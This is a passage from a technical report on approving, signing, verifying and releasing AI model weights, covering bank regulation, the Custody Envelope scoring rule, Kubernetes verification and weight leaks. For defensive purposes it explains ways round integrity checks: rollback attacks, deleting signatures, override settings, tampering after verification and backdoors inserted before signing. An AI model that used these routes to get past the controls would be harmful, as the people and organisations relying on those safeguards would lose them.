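SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, was the main US text on approving models in banks until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Fed issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the OCC's own copy of the 2011 guidance and the accompanying handbook booklet.

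The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", a critical review by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get something changed. Organisations easily overlook standing, but a junior analyst who can only comment on a popular project will not stop a bad model. The regulators do not insist on a separate validation department because they think a review's quality depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure.

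Validation involves reviewing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and monitoring it once it is in use. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If a business need is urgent, the bank may use the model before validating it, but should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A bank also validates models it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. Anyone who downloads open weights without the training data is in a similar position and has to rely more on testing.

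Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or develop, with enough information to judge the risks of each model and of all of them together. The combined view matters for AI because many products can share one base model. If ten departments fine-tune the same weights, a flaw in those weights may affect all ten, though each department would treat it as a small local risk when approving its own model.

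The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers conventional fraud-detection models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Each bank therefore has to work out suitable controls for language models and agents from its existing practices.

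The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework sorts uses by risk using seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the output can be explained, and where the system came from. Under this method, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

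Mayer Brown, another law firm, quotes the framework at greater length in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The OCC suggests that a bank describe each permitted use in terms it can test, and notes that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it reaches customers. Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". This is strict but sensible, because an unapproved use shows that the limit was not enforced, even if the result is good.

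### Behaviour that reviewers know only from samples

Ordinary software approval relies on the product having a specification and on the supplier being able to fix one fault without disturbing everything else. A tester can check a payroll program against the tax rules, and if a calculation is wrong, a programmer corrects it and reruns the tests. A language model has no comparable list of correct answers to every request, so reviewers must judge it by a sample of its answers, and even a sample with no faults proves little about the rest.

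Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a reviewer tries n requests chosen at random. The chance of seeing no failures at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, for large n:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A reviewer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model will handle 50,000 requests a day, that could mean up to about 150 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 150,000 tests with no failures.

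Even this depends on the tests resembling real use and the reviewer recognising every failure. It does not protect against a backdoor or an attacker who looks for inputs that cause failures.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing conventional software. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so a developer retrains it or puts a filter around it. Retraining can break behaviour that passed the previous tests, so an approver should rerun the full set, not only the test that failed.

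A supplier can change a hosted model after it has been tested, but cannot change pinned weights. Under the OCC's framework, as Steptoe summarises it, testing at a single point in time may be insufficient when outputs vary from run to run or when updates, prompts or outside changes alter a system's behaviour. Pinning the weights prevents only some of these changes, so the approval should also fix the standing instructions, the settings that control randomness, the precision of the file and the list of tools.

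An approval can become outdated even if the configuration stays the same, because researchers may later publish a new way to defeat the model's safeguards. Separate approvals can also miss dangers that arise only in combination. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that a series of individually authorised steps may lead to an outcome that no single decision considered. For example, a tool that reads customer records and another that sends email may each look acceptable, but an agent with both can send the records to a stranger. It is therefore better to approve a use, including the model and all its tools, than to approve each part alone.

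### What an approval record should contain

The record should let a person or a program look up an artifact by its digest and find out what the organisation has agreed to. Here is an example for a model that summarises customer complaints for a support team:

| Field | Example entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Hashes of the weights, chat template and configuration | Ties the decision to exact files |
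| Source | Publisher's account, commit and download date | Shows where the files came from |
| Licence | Name and version; commercial use allowed; a lawyer's name and review date | Records any conditions on use |
| Scan results | Tools, versions, dates and findings | Shows which files need another scan when a tool improves |
| Evaluations | Test set, settings, the exact 4-bit file tested, and results including failures | Lets someone repeat the tests |
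| Permitted use | May summarise complaints in one project for staff; may not write to customers or change tickets | Sets a limit that staff can test |
| Owner | The head of support, with a named deputy | Names the person who answers for the model and can stop it |
| Expiry | Six months after approval | Forces a fresh decision |
| Exceptions | One unfixed flaw in the serving software; the service has no internet access; ends in 30 days | Shows which rule does not apply, and until when |
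| Bill of materials | Base model, adapter, datasets, fine-tuning image and serving image | Helps to find everything that a bad component affects |

The permitted use needs the most careful wording. "Customer service support" is too vague to tell whether the model has exceeded it. Mayer Brown gives a better example, an agent that may answer questions about accounts and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that a central concern in bank examinations is whether AI systems do or access more than they should.

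The owner should be a person, not a team, and the approval should lapse or pass to a named successor when that person leaves. The approver should be someone else who has the authority to accept the risk. Approvers also need time. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that a high volume of approvals can make human oversight of an agent's actions ineffective. The same is probably true of model approvals.

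None of the four regulated settings offers a standard approval period for AI models. A year for low-risk internal uses and six months for anything that affects customers would be reasonable starting points. Some events should reopen the decision sooner: a new digest, a new purpose, an added tool, access to more sensitive data, a serious incident, or a new finding about a component. Shutting down a live service as soon as its approval expires may do more harm than good, so the owner should get warnings well in advance, and any extension should be recorded as an exception.

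An exception allows one departure from the rules for a stated reason and a limited time. It should include a temporary safeguard, such as cutting off internet access, and the approver should be senior enough to answer for the consequences. The organisation should also count its exceptions. If the same one keeps needing renewal, someone needs to fix the problem or change the rule.

A bill of materials for AI has to show which base model, adapter and datasets went into a model, as well as which software packages. The two main formats now have fields for this, which CycloneDX added in 2023 and SPDX in 2024.

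Much of the information comes from the publisher, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the weights. Many publishers of open-weight models describe their training data only in general terms, so an accurate list will often say "not disclosed". Purchased software needs a list too. Many vendors build their products on another company's model, and National Law Review warns that a bank may depend on that company without a contract with it or even knowing about it. Its article *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that existing vendors may add AI functions or change the underlying model without any change to the bank's contract. Contracts should therefore require the vendor to name the model and give notice before replacing it.

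### The Custody Envelope rule

An approver also needs a way to decide how strict to be. In June 2026 Brandes proposed a scoring rule called the Custody Envelope Threshold. "Custody" here means an organisation's control over what an artifact is, how it came in and how quickly staff can remove it. The approver scores the artifact in a particular use from 0 to 3 on four scales, shortened here:

| Score | Authority (A) | Identity (I) | Ingress (G) | Revocation (R) |
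|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not run or affect anything | A moving reference, such as "latest" | Anyone fetches it from the internet | No inventory and no way to block it |
| 1 | Runs locally or in tests, without sensitive credentials | A name whose contents can change | Developers fetch it after informal checks | Staff remove it by hand from places they know about |
| 2 | Runs in builds, in staging or on staff machines, with access to source code or limited secrets | A pinned version or digest | It comes through an internal registry or proxy | Staff can block or replace it centrally |
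| 3 | Can affect production, credentials or regulated work | Pinned, with signatures or similar proof | It comes only through enforced approval, scanning and logging | Staff can find and remove it quickly, with an audit record |

The organisation can defend admitting the artifact directly if:

min(I, G, R) ≥ A

In words, even the weakest of the three controls must match the artifact's authority. The shortfall, or deficit, is:

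D = A − min(I, G, R), or zero if the result is negative

Brandes uses the minimum because strength in one control does not make up for weakness in another. A pinned digest is little help in an emergency if nobody knows which machines run the file.

Suppose a company wants to put a model into production, where its authority is 3. The company has pinned the digest (I = 2) and brought the file in through its internal registry (G = 2), but staff would have to remove it from each server by hand (R = 1):

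D = 3 − min(2, 2, 1) = 3 − 1 = 2

Better revocation alone would not be enough. Raising R to 3 leaves I and G at 2, so the deficit falls only to 1, and the company would have to raise all three controls to 3 for production. It can instead reduce the model's authority by running it in an isolated staging system, a rehearsal environment without access to production:

D = 2 − min(2, 2, 1) = 1

If the security team then sets up a central block, R rises to 2 and the deficit disappears:

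D = 2 − min(2, 2, 2) = 0

The company can now test the model in staging while it adds signatures, enforced intake and faster removal for production.

Equal deficits can require very different amounts of work. Brandes's own example is an open model that needs custom code from its repository and serves users in production. He gives it a 3 for authority and a 1 for each of the three controls, so the deficit is again 2, but here all three controls are weak. He predicts that an organisation under heavy scrutiny would obtain such a model through a vendor's managed catalogue. His scheme also allows an organisation to route the artifact through a proxy, restrict it by policy, turn it into an internally owned version, or reject it.

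The rule is a proposal by one independent researcher, Brandes, who illustrates it with scores he assigned himself. He has not completed the validation study he describes, in which separate people would score real cases and compare the rule's predictions with what organisations did. The scores are rankings, so a step from 1 to 2 may be small on one scale and large on another.

The rule also leaves out model behaviour, licensing and privacy, which Brandes treats as separate decisions, so a model with a backdoor could score 3 on identity, ingress and revocation. A high revocation score covers only the organisation's own systems. The rule works best as a check on how an organisation handles an artifact, alongside tests of what the artifact does.

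### Delay, workarounds and fast lanes

Slow approval encourages people to go around the registry. There seem to be no reliable public figures for how long organisations take to approve AI artifacts, and complaints about ATO delays do not show how long a well-run review of a model should take. An organisation can measure its own approval times by recording when each request is made and decided. It should compare both the median and the slowest tenth with each team's blocked downloads.

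Shorter reviews for low-risk requests can save much of the reviewers' time. Suppose a company receives 30 requests a month and a full review takes two working days. Reviewing them all in full would take 60 working days a month, or three full-time reviewers. If 20 of the requests are low-risk and need only two hours each, the total falls to about 25 days. Larger organisations cannot review everything individually. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026, Edwards reports. Spending one hour on each agent would take one full-time reviewer more than 50 years. At that scale, approvers have to set conditions for whole categories, such as agents that use an approved model and have no tools that can change or send anything.

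Several existing schemes provide a lighter route:

| Scheme | What qualifies | What the organisation still does |
|---|---|---|
| "Standard change" in company IT | A routine change of a kind that managers have already approved | Follows the set procedure and logs the change |
| Immaterial models in the Federal Reserve's guidance | Models with little effect on the bank's business and no important purpose | Lists them, monitors performance and watches for wider use |
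| Lowest tier in the OCC's framework | Uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data | Uses its judgement, since the tier has no fixed list of controls |
| Custody Envelope with A = 1 | Local or test use without sensitive credentials | Scores at least 1 on identity, ingress and revocation |

The OCC's conditions are the easiest to apply to language models because they concern data and human control, which reviewers can ask about directly on a request form. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four tiers, from Tier 1 (most critical) to Tier 4 (lowest risk). According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC places real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. Requests for either use should therefore not get fast-track approval.

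A workable fast lane might approve a model automatically for 90 days if it comes from a verified publisher, has a licence on a pre-approved list and passes the scans. The requester would also have to use only public data and have a person read every output. The fast lane must keep the scans and digests, because a malicious file can attack a computer however modest the intended use. Accepting a score of 1 for identity or ingress, as Brandes's rule would for low-authority uses, is therefore too lenient for files from a public hub.

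The main danger is that a low-risk use gradually becomes a riskier one. A team might start by summarising public reports and later paste in customer letters. The fast lane should therefore give the model an account that cannot reach customer data, so the team has to make a new request before expanding the use.

Regulators are still working out how much freedom to allow. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC requested comments on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from "appropriately controlled experimentation". The FDIC's concern is reasonable, given that Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at Grant Thornton, said in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) that AI adoption often outpaces banks' ability to put controls in place. An experiment with a named owner,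 an end date and no access to live accounts would be much easier to defend to an examiner than an unrecorded one.

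## Making sure only approved files run

An approval applies to particular files, but the machine that runs a model usually fetches its own copy, perhaps months later and from a different server. Someone may have changed the files in the meantime, by accident or on purpose, so the organisation needs an automatic check that the files about to run are the ones it approved.

### Signing a list of digests

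A model is usually a folder containing several weight files, a configuration, a chat template and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Checking the whole model requires a list of every file's path and digest. But an attacker who can replace the files on a server can probably replace a list stored beside them too.

A digital signature protects the list. The signer uses a private key to compute a short value from the list, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list. An attacker can edit the list but cannot produce a valid signature for the edited version. The files and the signature can therefore travel by an insecure route, as long as the recipient got the public key from a source it trusts.

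The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for such signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the whole list and sits in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model of any size or format without repackaging it. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS tool, the signature file has three layers. The innermost is a statement with the paths and digests. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds whatever the recipient needs to verify that signature, such as a certificate.

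A full check before use has four steps:

1. Verify the signature on the list against the signer the organisation expects.
2. Confirm that the model's name and version match the approval record.
3. Compute the digest of every file and compare it with the list.
4. Refuse to start the model if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

Naming the expected signer is essential because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key and produce a mathematically valid signature. Sigstore's tool has no default signer, so the user has to supply one. The tool also compares the files with the list, but the organisation needs its own rule for the model's name and version.

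Signers can use a company certificate, an ordinary pair of keys or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign anything with it until the owner notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how short-lived certificates reduce this risk. A person or an automated training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records each signing in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The log can reveal signatures a company did not authorise, such as a rogue employee's, but only if someone monitors it.

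### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tool but calls the feature experimental. It tells users to check that the signer is "Granite.Preview@ibm.com". NVIDIA also uses OMS to sign agent skills. Each signature covers the skill's whole folder, including the instructions and scripts, according to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

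Most publishers seem not to sign their models. According to the summary of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a talk at DevConf.CZ in June 2026, AI models "almost never" get signed, although this is the speaker's impression and not a count.

Customers may also never check a published signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but customers have to verify the signature themselves. Under its instructions, they download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. A cautious customer would download the certificate once, confirm it by another route and keep it for later checks.

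A company can sign the files itself when a model passes approval, and set its production machines to accept only that signature. The same check works for every model, whether or not the publisher signed it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) also recommends that the organisation using a model decide which claims to trust, because it can then react faster when a supplier is compromised. For example, it could stop accepting a publisher's signatures the day it learns that someone has stolen the publisher's key.

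### Why a secure registry is not enough

Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures are needed even when a good registry checks publishers' identities, encrypts downloads and keeps logs, because those protections cover only direct downloads from the registry and do not stay with a file afterwards.

The argument for signing models depends on how many parties handle the file. If a developer sends a model directly to a partner over a secure connection, the two already trust each other and a signature is optional. A public registry adds a third party that both must trust. A mirror (a server that keeps copies of another server's files), a company proxy or a delivery network adds a fourth, and the registry cannot control what that party serves. The fourth party might serve an outdated copy because of a fault, or a malicious one because of a break-in.

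A military network without an internet connection may receive models on a removable drive. Staff on that network cannot check the files against the registry, but they can verify them with a signature and a trusted public key. The usual Sigstore check has to contact public servers, so they need either a signature made with an ordinary key or company certificate, or a private copy of Sigstore's services.

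Registries can fail too. Kalu and Davis cite RubyGems, the main registry for the Ruby programming language. In 2013, an attacker ran code on its servers, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016, the operators found a bug that could have let someone replace certain uploaded packages.

An organisation that recorded its own digests at intake already has much of the protection that signatures offer. But for each new model, it still has to send the correct digests to every machine by a route an attacker cannot alter. With signatures, the machines need only the signer's public key, which can stay the same for years.

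### Where a check can act in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. A pod's definition lists its images, and an admission check can read the definition and refuse the pod before it starts. If the definition identifies an image by digest, the check can compare that digest with the approved list and verify the signature. The software that downloads the image then confirms that the content matches the digest. This works well for fine-tuning images and other ordinary containers.

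Models are often delivered separately from the container image. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studied KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, which usually works this way. Its storage initializer, a helper program, downloads the weights from object storage or a public hub after the pod has passed the admission check. The check therefore has access to the address of the files but not their contents. Even if it looked up what the address currently points to, someone could change the files before the download begins. The flaws in Diffusers came from a similar gap between the trust check and the loading of code.

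KServe has four ways to deliver a model, though one was still awaiting review when Kliukovkin wrote. The times are medians for a 140 GB artifact, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits:

| Delivery path | How the model arrives | Where a check can act | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar image | In a second container that runs beside the model server | Before the pod starts | 76.7 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
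| Image volume | Kubernetes attaches an image as a read-only folder | Before the pod starts | 76.4 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Image fetched by the storage initializer | The initializer downloads an image from a registry and unpacks it | During the download | Not measured | Not measured |
| Object storage | The initializer downloads loose files | During the download | 38.6 minutes | 40.7 minutes |

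Packaging a model as an image is therefore not enough to make an admission check possible. When the storage initializer fetches the image, the digest appears only as a setting for that program, and the download happens after admission. Image volumes avoid this but need a recent version of Kubernetes, which has enabled them by default since version 1.35. Common admission tools also need extra configuration to find references to these volumes. An organisation should test its check with a deliberately unsigned model.

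### What checking costs

Later starts are much faster with images because Kubernetes keeps a copy on the machine. The object-storage path downloads the whole model again each time, so starting another copy of the service takes 208 times as long as with an image volume. The first start with an image takes about twice as long as a plain download because the container software handles all the data twice, first writing the image to disk and then unpacking it.

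An image volume makes up for its slow first start the second time the model runs on a machine:

image volume: 4,585.5 + 11.7 = 4,597.2 seconds

object storage: 2,318.8 + 2,441.6 = 4,760.4 seconds

A company that runs each model once on a temporary machine would do better with object storage, while one that often starts more copies of the same model would benefit from images.

For models in object storage, the cost of a check depends on when it happens. Kliukovkin measured a plain 140 GB download at 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived changed this by less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the data came in. Hashing the files after the download raised the total to 3,407 seconds:

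(3,406.8 − 2,220.4) ÷ 2,220.4 = 53%

Hashing after the download took nearly 20 extra minutes because the test machine had only 32 GB of memory and had to read almost everything from disk again. Long delays give engineers a reason to turn a check off, so hashing during the download is also safer in practice.

These results come from one machine that held both the registry and the object store, so they don't include wider network delays. The artifacts were random data with a very small working model added. Random data is a fair substitute for measuring transfers, since real weights hardly compress either, but the test left out the time a large model needs to load onto GPUs. The test disk was limited to 125 MiB a second, and on much faster storage, hashing could become the slowest step. There is a hint of this in the 2 GB test, where hashing during the download raised the time from 1.4 to 2.3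 seconds, but Kliukovkin draws no conclusion from such short runs.

Kliukovkin also wrote the code for two of the delivery paths, the image volume and the image fetched by the initializer, so he has an interest in the outcome. He discloses this and has released his data and test programs so others can repeat the work. He also reports an unflattering result, the slow first start.

When he wrote, KServe had not adopted his proposal to check files during download, and he had measured the overhead of hashing but not of verifying signatures. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the project's separate add-on for Kubernetes, which adds a verification step to a pod and stops the model server from starting if the step fails. The add-on checks files already on a storage volume, so it has to read them in full. It is also immature, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026) still listed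 Red Hat's version as a "Tech Preview" in August 2026.

### Old versions and missing signatures

A signature stays valid after the signer has replaced the model. Suppose a company signs version 1 of its complaint summariser in January, discovers in March that it reveals customers' names, and signs a corrected version 2. An attacker with access to the storage could then put back version 1 with its genuine signature. A system that checks only the signer and the digests would run the faulty model, because both are correct. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. The attacker could also substitute a different model that the company had signed.

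Kliukovkin's proposal checks that the model's name matches the expected one, and also checks the version if the signature includes it. A stricter method is to put the digest of the approved list in the deployment settings, so that no other version can run. The digest then has to change with every update, which the job that promotes approved models can reasonably handle. Neither method helps if the attacker can edit the deployment settings.

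An attacker can also delete the signature. If the check lets unsigned models start, deleting that one file bypasses it. The check has to block a model whenever it cannot finish verifying it, including when the verification program crashes or cannot reach a server it needs. This means an attacker with access to the storage can stop the service by deleting signatures. Kliukovkin accepts that risk, and for most uses an outage is better than running an unknown model.

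Many organisations will want to begin with a warning mode, which records a failed check but still starts the model. This shows how many existing services enforcement would block. An organisation should set an end date for warning mode and let only central administrators grant extensions. Otherwise, a team with a failing model can stay in warning mode.

When Kubernetes creates a pod, Sigstore's add-on checks it only if it has a particular label, so a team that forgets the label gets no check and no error. A separate admission rule should refuse any model-serving pod without the label. Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller* also documents settings on individual pods that override the central policy, including one that permits files not on the signed list. An attacker could use that setting to add a Python file to an otherwise genuine model. Few people should be able to change these settings.

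### Changes after the check

A startup check only verifies the files as they are at that moment. In KServe, the verified files sit in a folder that other containers in the same pod may be able to change. If the model server crashes and restarts without the rest of the pod, it rereads the folder without repeating the check. KServe gives the model server read-only access, but another container with write permission could still change the files.

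Sigstore's add-on can repeat its check at intervals, such as every ten minutes. If a later check fails, the add-on records the error and marks the pod as not ready. Kubernetes normally stops sending requests to such a pod, but the model server keeps running, and it may have used the altered files for up to ten minutes before the failed check. Each check also reads the whole model, which is a heavy load for a 140 GB file.

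Checking the weights as they enter GPU memory leaves less time for tampering. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that computes the hashes on the GPU. Its fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most large services, and the system supports only NVIDIA GPUs. It also assumes that the user's verification software is secure. An attacker with full control of the machine could disable the check or change the weights after they load.

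Most organisations should take simpler precautions first. The model folder should be read-only for every container once the download is complete, and few people should be able to open a command line in a running pod. Restarting the whole pod after a crash, instead of only the model server, makes the check run again.

### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the key's holder, or someone who had taken control of the key, signed these exact files. It does not show that the model is safe. The accounts that published poisoned GGUF models on Hugging Face in November 2026 could have signed them, and the signatures would have passed every check against those accounts' identities. The developer of postmark-mcp could also have validly signed the version that copied users' emails, since he added the harmful line himself.

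An honest publisher can sign a harmful model without knowing it. Google (2025) states that its approach lets users trust a model if they assume nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an attacker changes the training data or inserts a backdoor before signing, the resulting model still gets a genuine signature. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature cannot reveal earlier tampering. Signing at the end of training and again at each later step would shorten the period in which a change could go unnoticed, but would not show whether the training data was clean.

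The signer may also be someone other than the developer. NVIDIA's catalogue includes versions of Meta's Llama models, and NVIDIA's signature on one of them shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that Meta approved any changes NVIDIA made to prepare them.

A publisher's signature does not show that the organisation has approved the model for a particular use. The files and signature stay the same when someone puts the model to a new use. The admission check should therefore compare the permitted use in the approval record with the service, data and tools in the deployment settings. The organisation can run this check only on machines it controls.

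## Releasing weights to selected outsiders

A developer that gives its weights to another organisation has to exercise most of its control before the transfer, by choosing who gets access and in what form.

### Five forms of access

A developer can limit a model to selected users without giving them a copy. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes two such schemes. Anthropic offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak. Both companies keep the weights, so they can end a partner's access.

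| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Run, change and pass on the files without asking anyone | Publish corrections and enforce the licence against known users |
| Gated repository | The same, once the developer or the hub accepts a request | Refuse further downloads |
| Vetted researchers under contract | The same in practice, though the contract forbids some of it | Ask for proof of security, demand deletion, sue |
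| Secure environment | Run, examine and sometimes retrain the model on machines that the developer or a trusted host controls | Log the work, inspect results before they leave, end access |
| API | Send requests and read the answers | Monitor, filter and revoke |

The right kind of access depends on what the outsider needs to do. A researcher who wants to know which prompts produce dangerous answers can work through an API. Someone studying the model's internal activity, or how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, usually needs the weights, but can use them in a secure environment without downloading them. The researcher logs in remotely, runs code in that environment and asks a reviewer to release the results. This is slower than working on one's own machines, and the host has to pay for the GPUs and the reviewers.

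A hospital that cannot send patient records outside its own network has a stronger case for receiving a copy of the weights. It could sign a contract, or receive encrypted weights that only approved hardware can decrypt.

Contracts, like licences, offer little protection against a person who posts the files anonymously or against a foreign army. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence forbids.

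### What a gated request proves

A gated repository, the commonest of the restricted forms, is a download page that releases files only to accounts whose request has succeeded. A University of Virginia guide takes readers through a request for one of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face. They open an account, verify an email address, create an access token, describe their intended use and accept Meta's terms. Each step proves rather little:

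| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email check | The applicant can read mail at that address | Their real name and employer |
| Request form | Someone using the account entered these details and accepted the terms | Whether the details are true |
| Automatic approval | Nothing more than the form does | Everything a reviewer might have asked |
| Manual approval | The model's owner decided to accept the request | How carefully anyone looked |
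| Token | The program downloading the files has a key to the account | Who is running the program |

By default, Hugging Face automatically approves requests for access to a model. According to its *Hub documentation*, any user can download the model once they have shared their personal information. Model owners have to switch on manual approval.

Access always goes to an individual rather than an organisation, which is a problem for the many companies that run internal registries. If a company's proxy fetches a gated model with one engineer's token, that engineer has accepted the terms, but hundreds of colleagues can download the stored copy. The company should include the terms in the approval record and restrict the approved copy to people the terms allow.

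A token works like a password for programs. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that a "fine-grained" token can be limited to specific models, which reduces what a thief can access. This restriction does not strengthen the original identity check.

Hugging Face offers Dell's customers container images without weights. When the container starts, it downloads the model using the customer's token, so the model's access check still applies. An image that already contains the weights needs its own access check, because anyone who can pull the image also gets the model.

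Developers sometimes offer the same weights through two channels, and the access decisions can differ. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone who had obtained the model from Meta's site could not get it on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's employees, not Hugging Face, decide manual requests, and suggested trying another available model. The explanation comes from only one user, but the suggestion is realistic because a rejected applicant has plenty of alternatives.

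Some developers use a download gate only to record consent. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, says that the gate for Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions, records agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The developers publish the weights under Apache 2.0, which allows redistribution, so anyone who downloads the model can repost it without a gate. They do not claim that their documents are legally sufficient.

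A developer that wants to exclude dangerous users has to do more. It can contact the institution separately to confirm the applicant's job, ask for a research plan, and have someone with authority to bind the institution sign the agreement. These checks might take hours per applicant, which is manageable for 20 laboratories but not for 20,000 downloads.

### Gates and licence terms that later copies lose

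A gate applies to one repository, so it does not restrict copies uploaded elsewhere. There seems to be no published count of ungated copies of gated models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses human annotations of whether models on Hugging Face were gated and whether access required more than a username and email address, but these describe the original page, not what recipients did with the files. Counting the copies would require comparing weights, because an uploader can change the name and digest.

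Licence terms can also disappear from view, without any hacking, when developers release a model built from someone else's. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 45 medical models, of which 51.1% had no gate, 35.6% had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, and 15 had both. Two of the 45, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and MedReason-8B, carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence although their developers built them from a Llama 3.1 model whose own licence sets extra conditions on redistribution. A company that read only MedReason-8B's licence label would miss those conditions. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

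A model's access terms can also conflict with its licence. Prov-GigaPath, a model for analysing tissue images, has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its access form limits it to research. The download terms for CONCH, another tissue-image model, forbid commercial use of any model trained on its outputs. CONCH's developer would struggle to detect such training, let alone prove it.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a derivative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the term could cover a fine-tuned model, a model's outputs, or a second model trained on those outputs. In its sample, 17.8% of models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate use policy. A later uploader can omit a separate policy more easily than a clause in the licence.

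### LLaMA, Miqu and what has leaked since

Two well-known leaks began with people who had permission to hold the weights.

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to academics and other researchers case by case, for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people who download a file also supply it to others, so no single server holds the only copy. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then the files were widely available. Within weeks, hobbyists had written software that ran the smaller models on laptops. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for open download that July.

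The second leak came from a business customer. In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on 31 January that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was a quantized and watermarked version of an old model retrained from Llama 2. Such a watermark is a hidden mark that can help identify whose copy leaked. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not publicly demand the model's removal.

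Meta had approved many individual researchers, and Mistral had dealt with companies. In each case, one person leaked the weights without a break-in. Nobody has published how many people and organisations held the files, so a leak rate cannot be calculated.

No later leak of weights by a chosen recipient seems to have become public. A different kind of leak occurred in March 2026, when a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), which mentions no weights among them.

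The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring. A thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to post it, and a customer who discovers a leak may prefer not to tell the developer. The makers of the most capable closed models also mostly offer hosted access, so fewer outsiders have weights they could leak.

### How the risk grows with each holder

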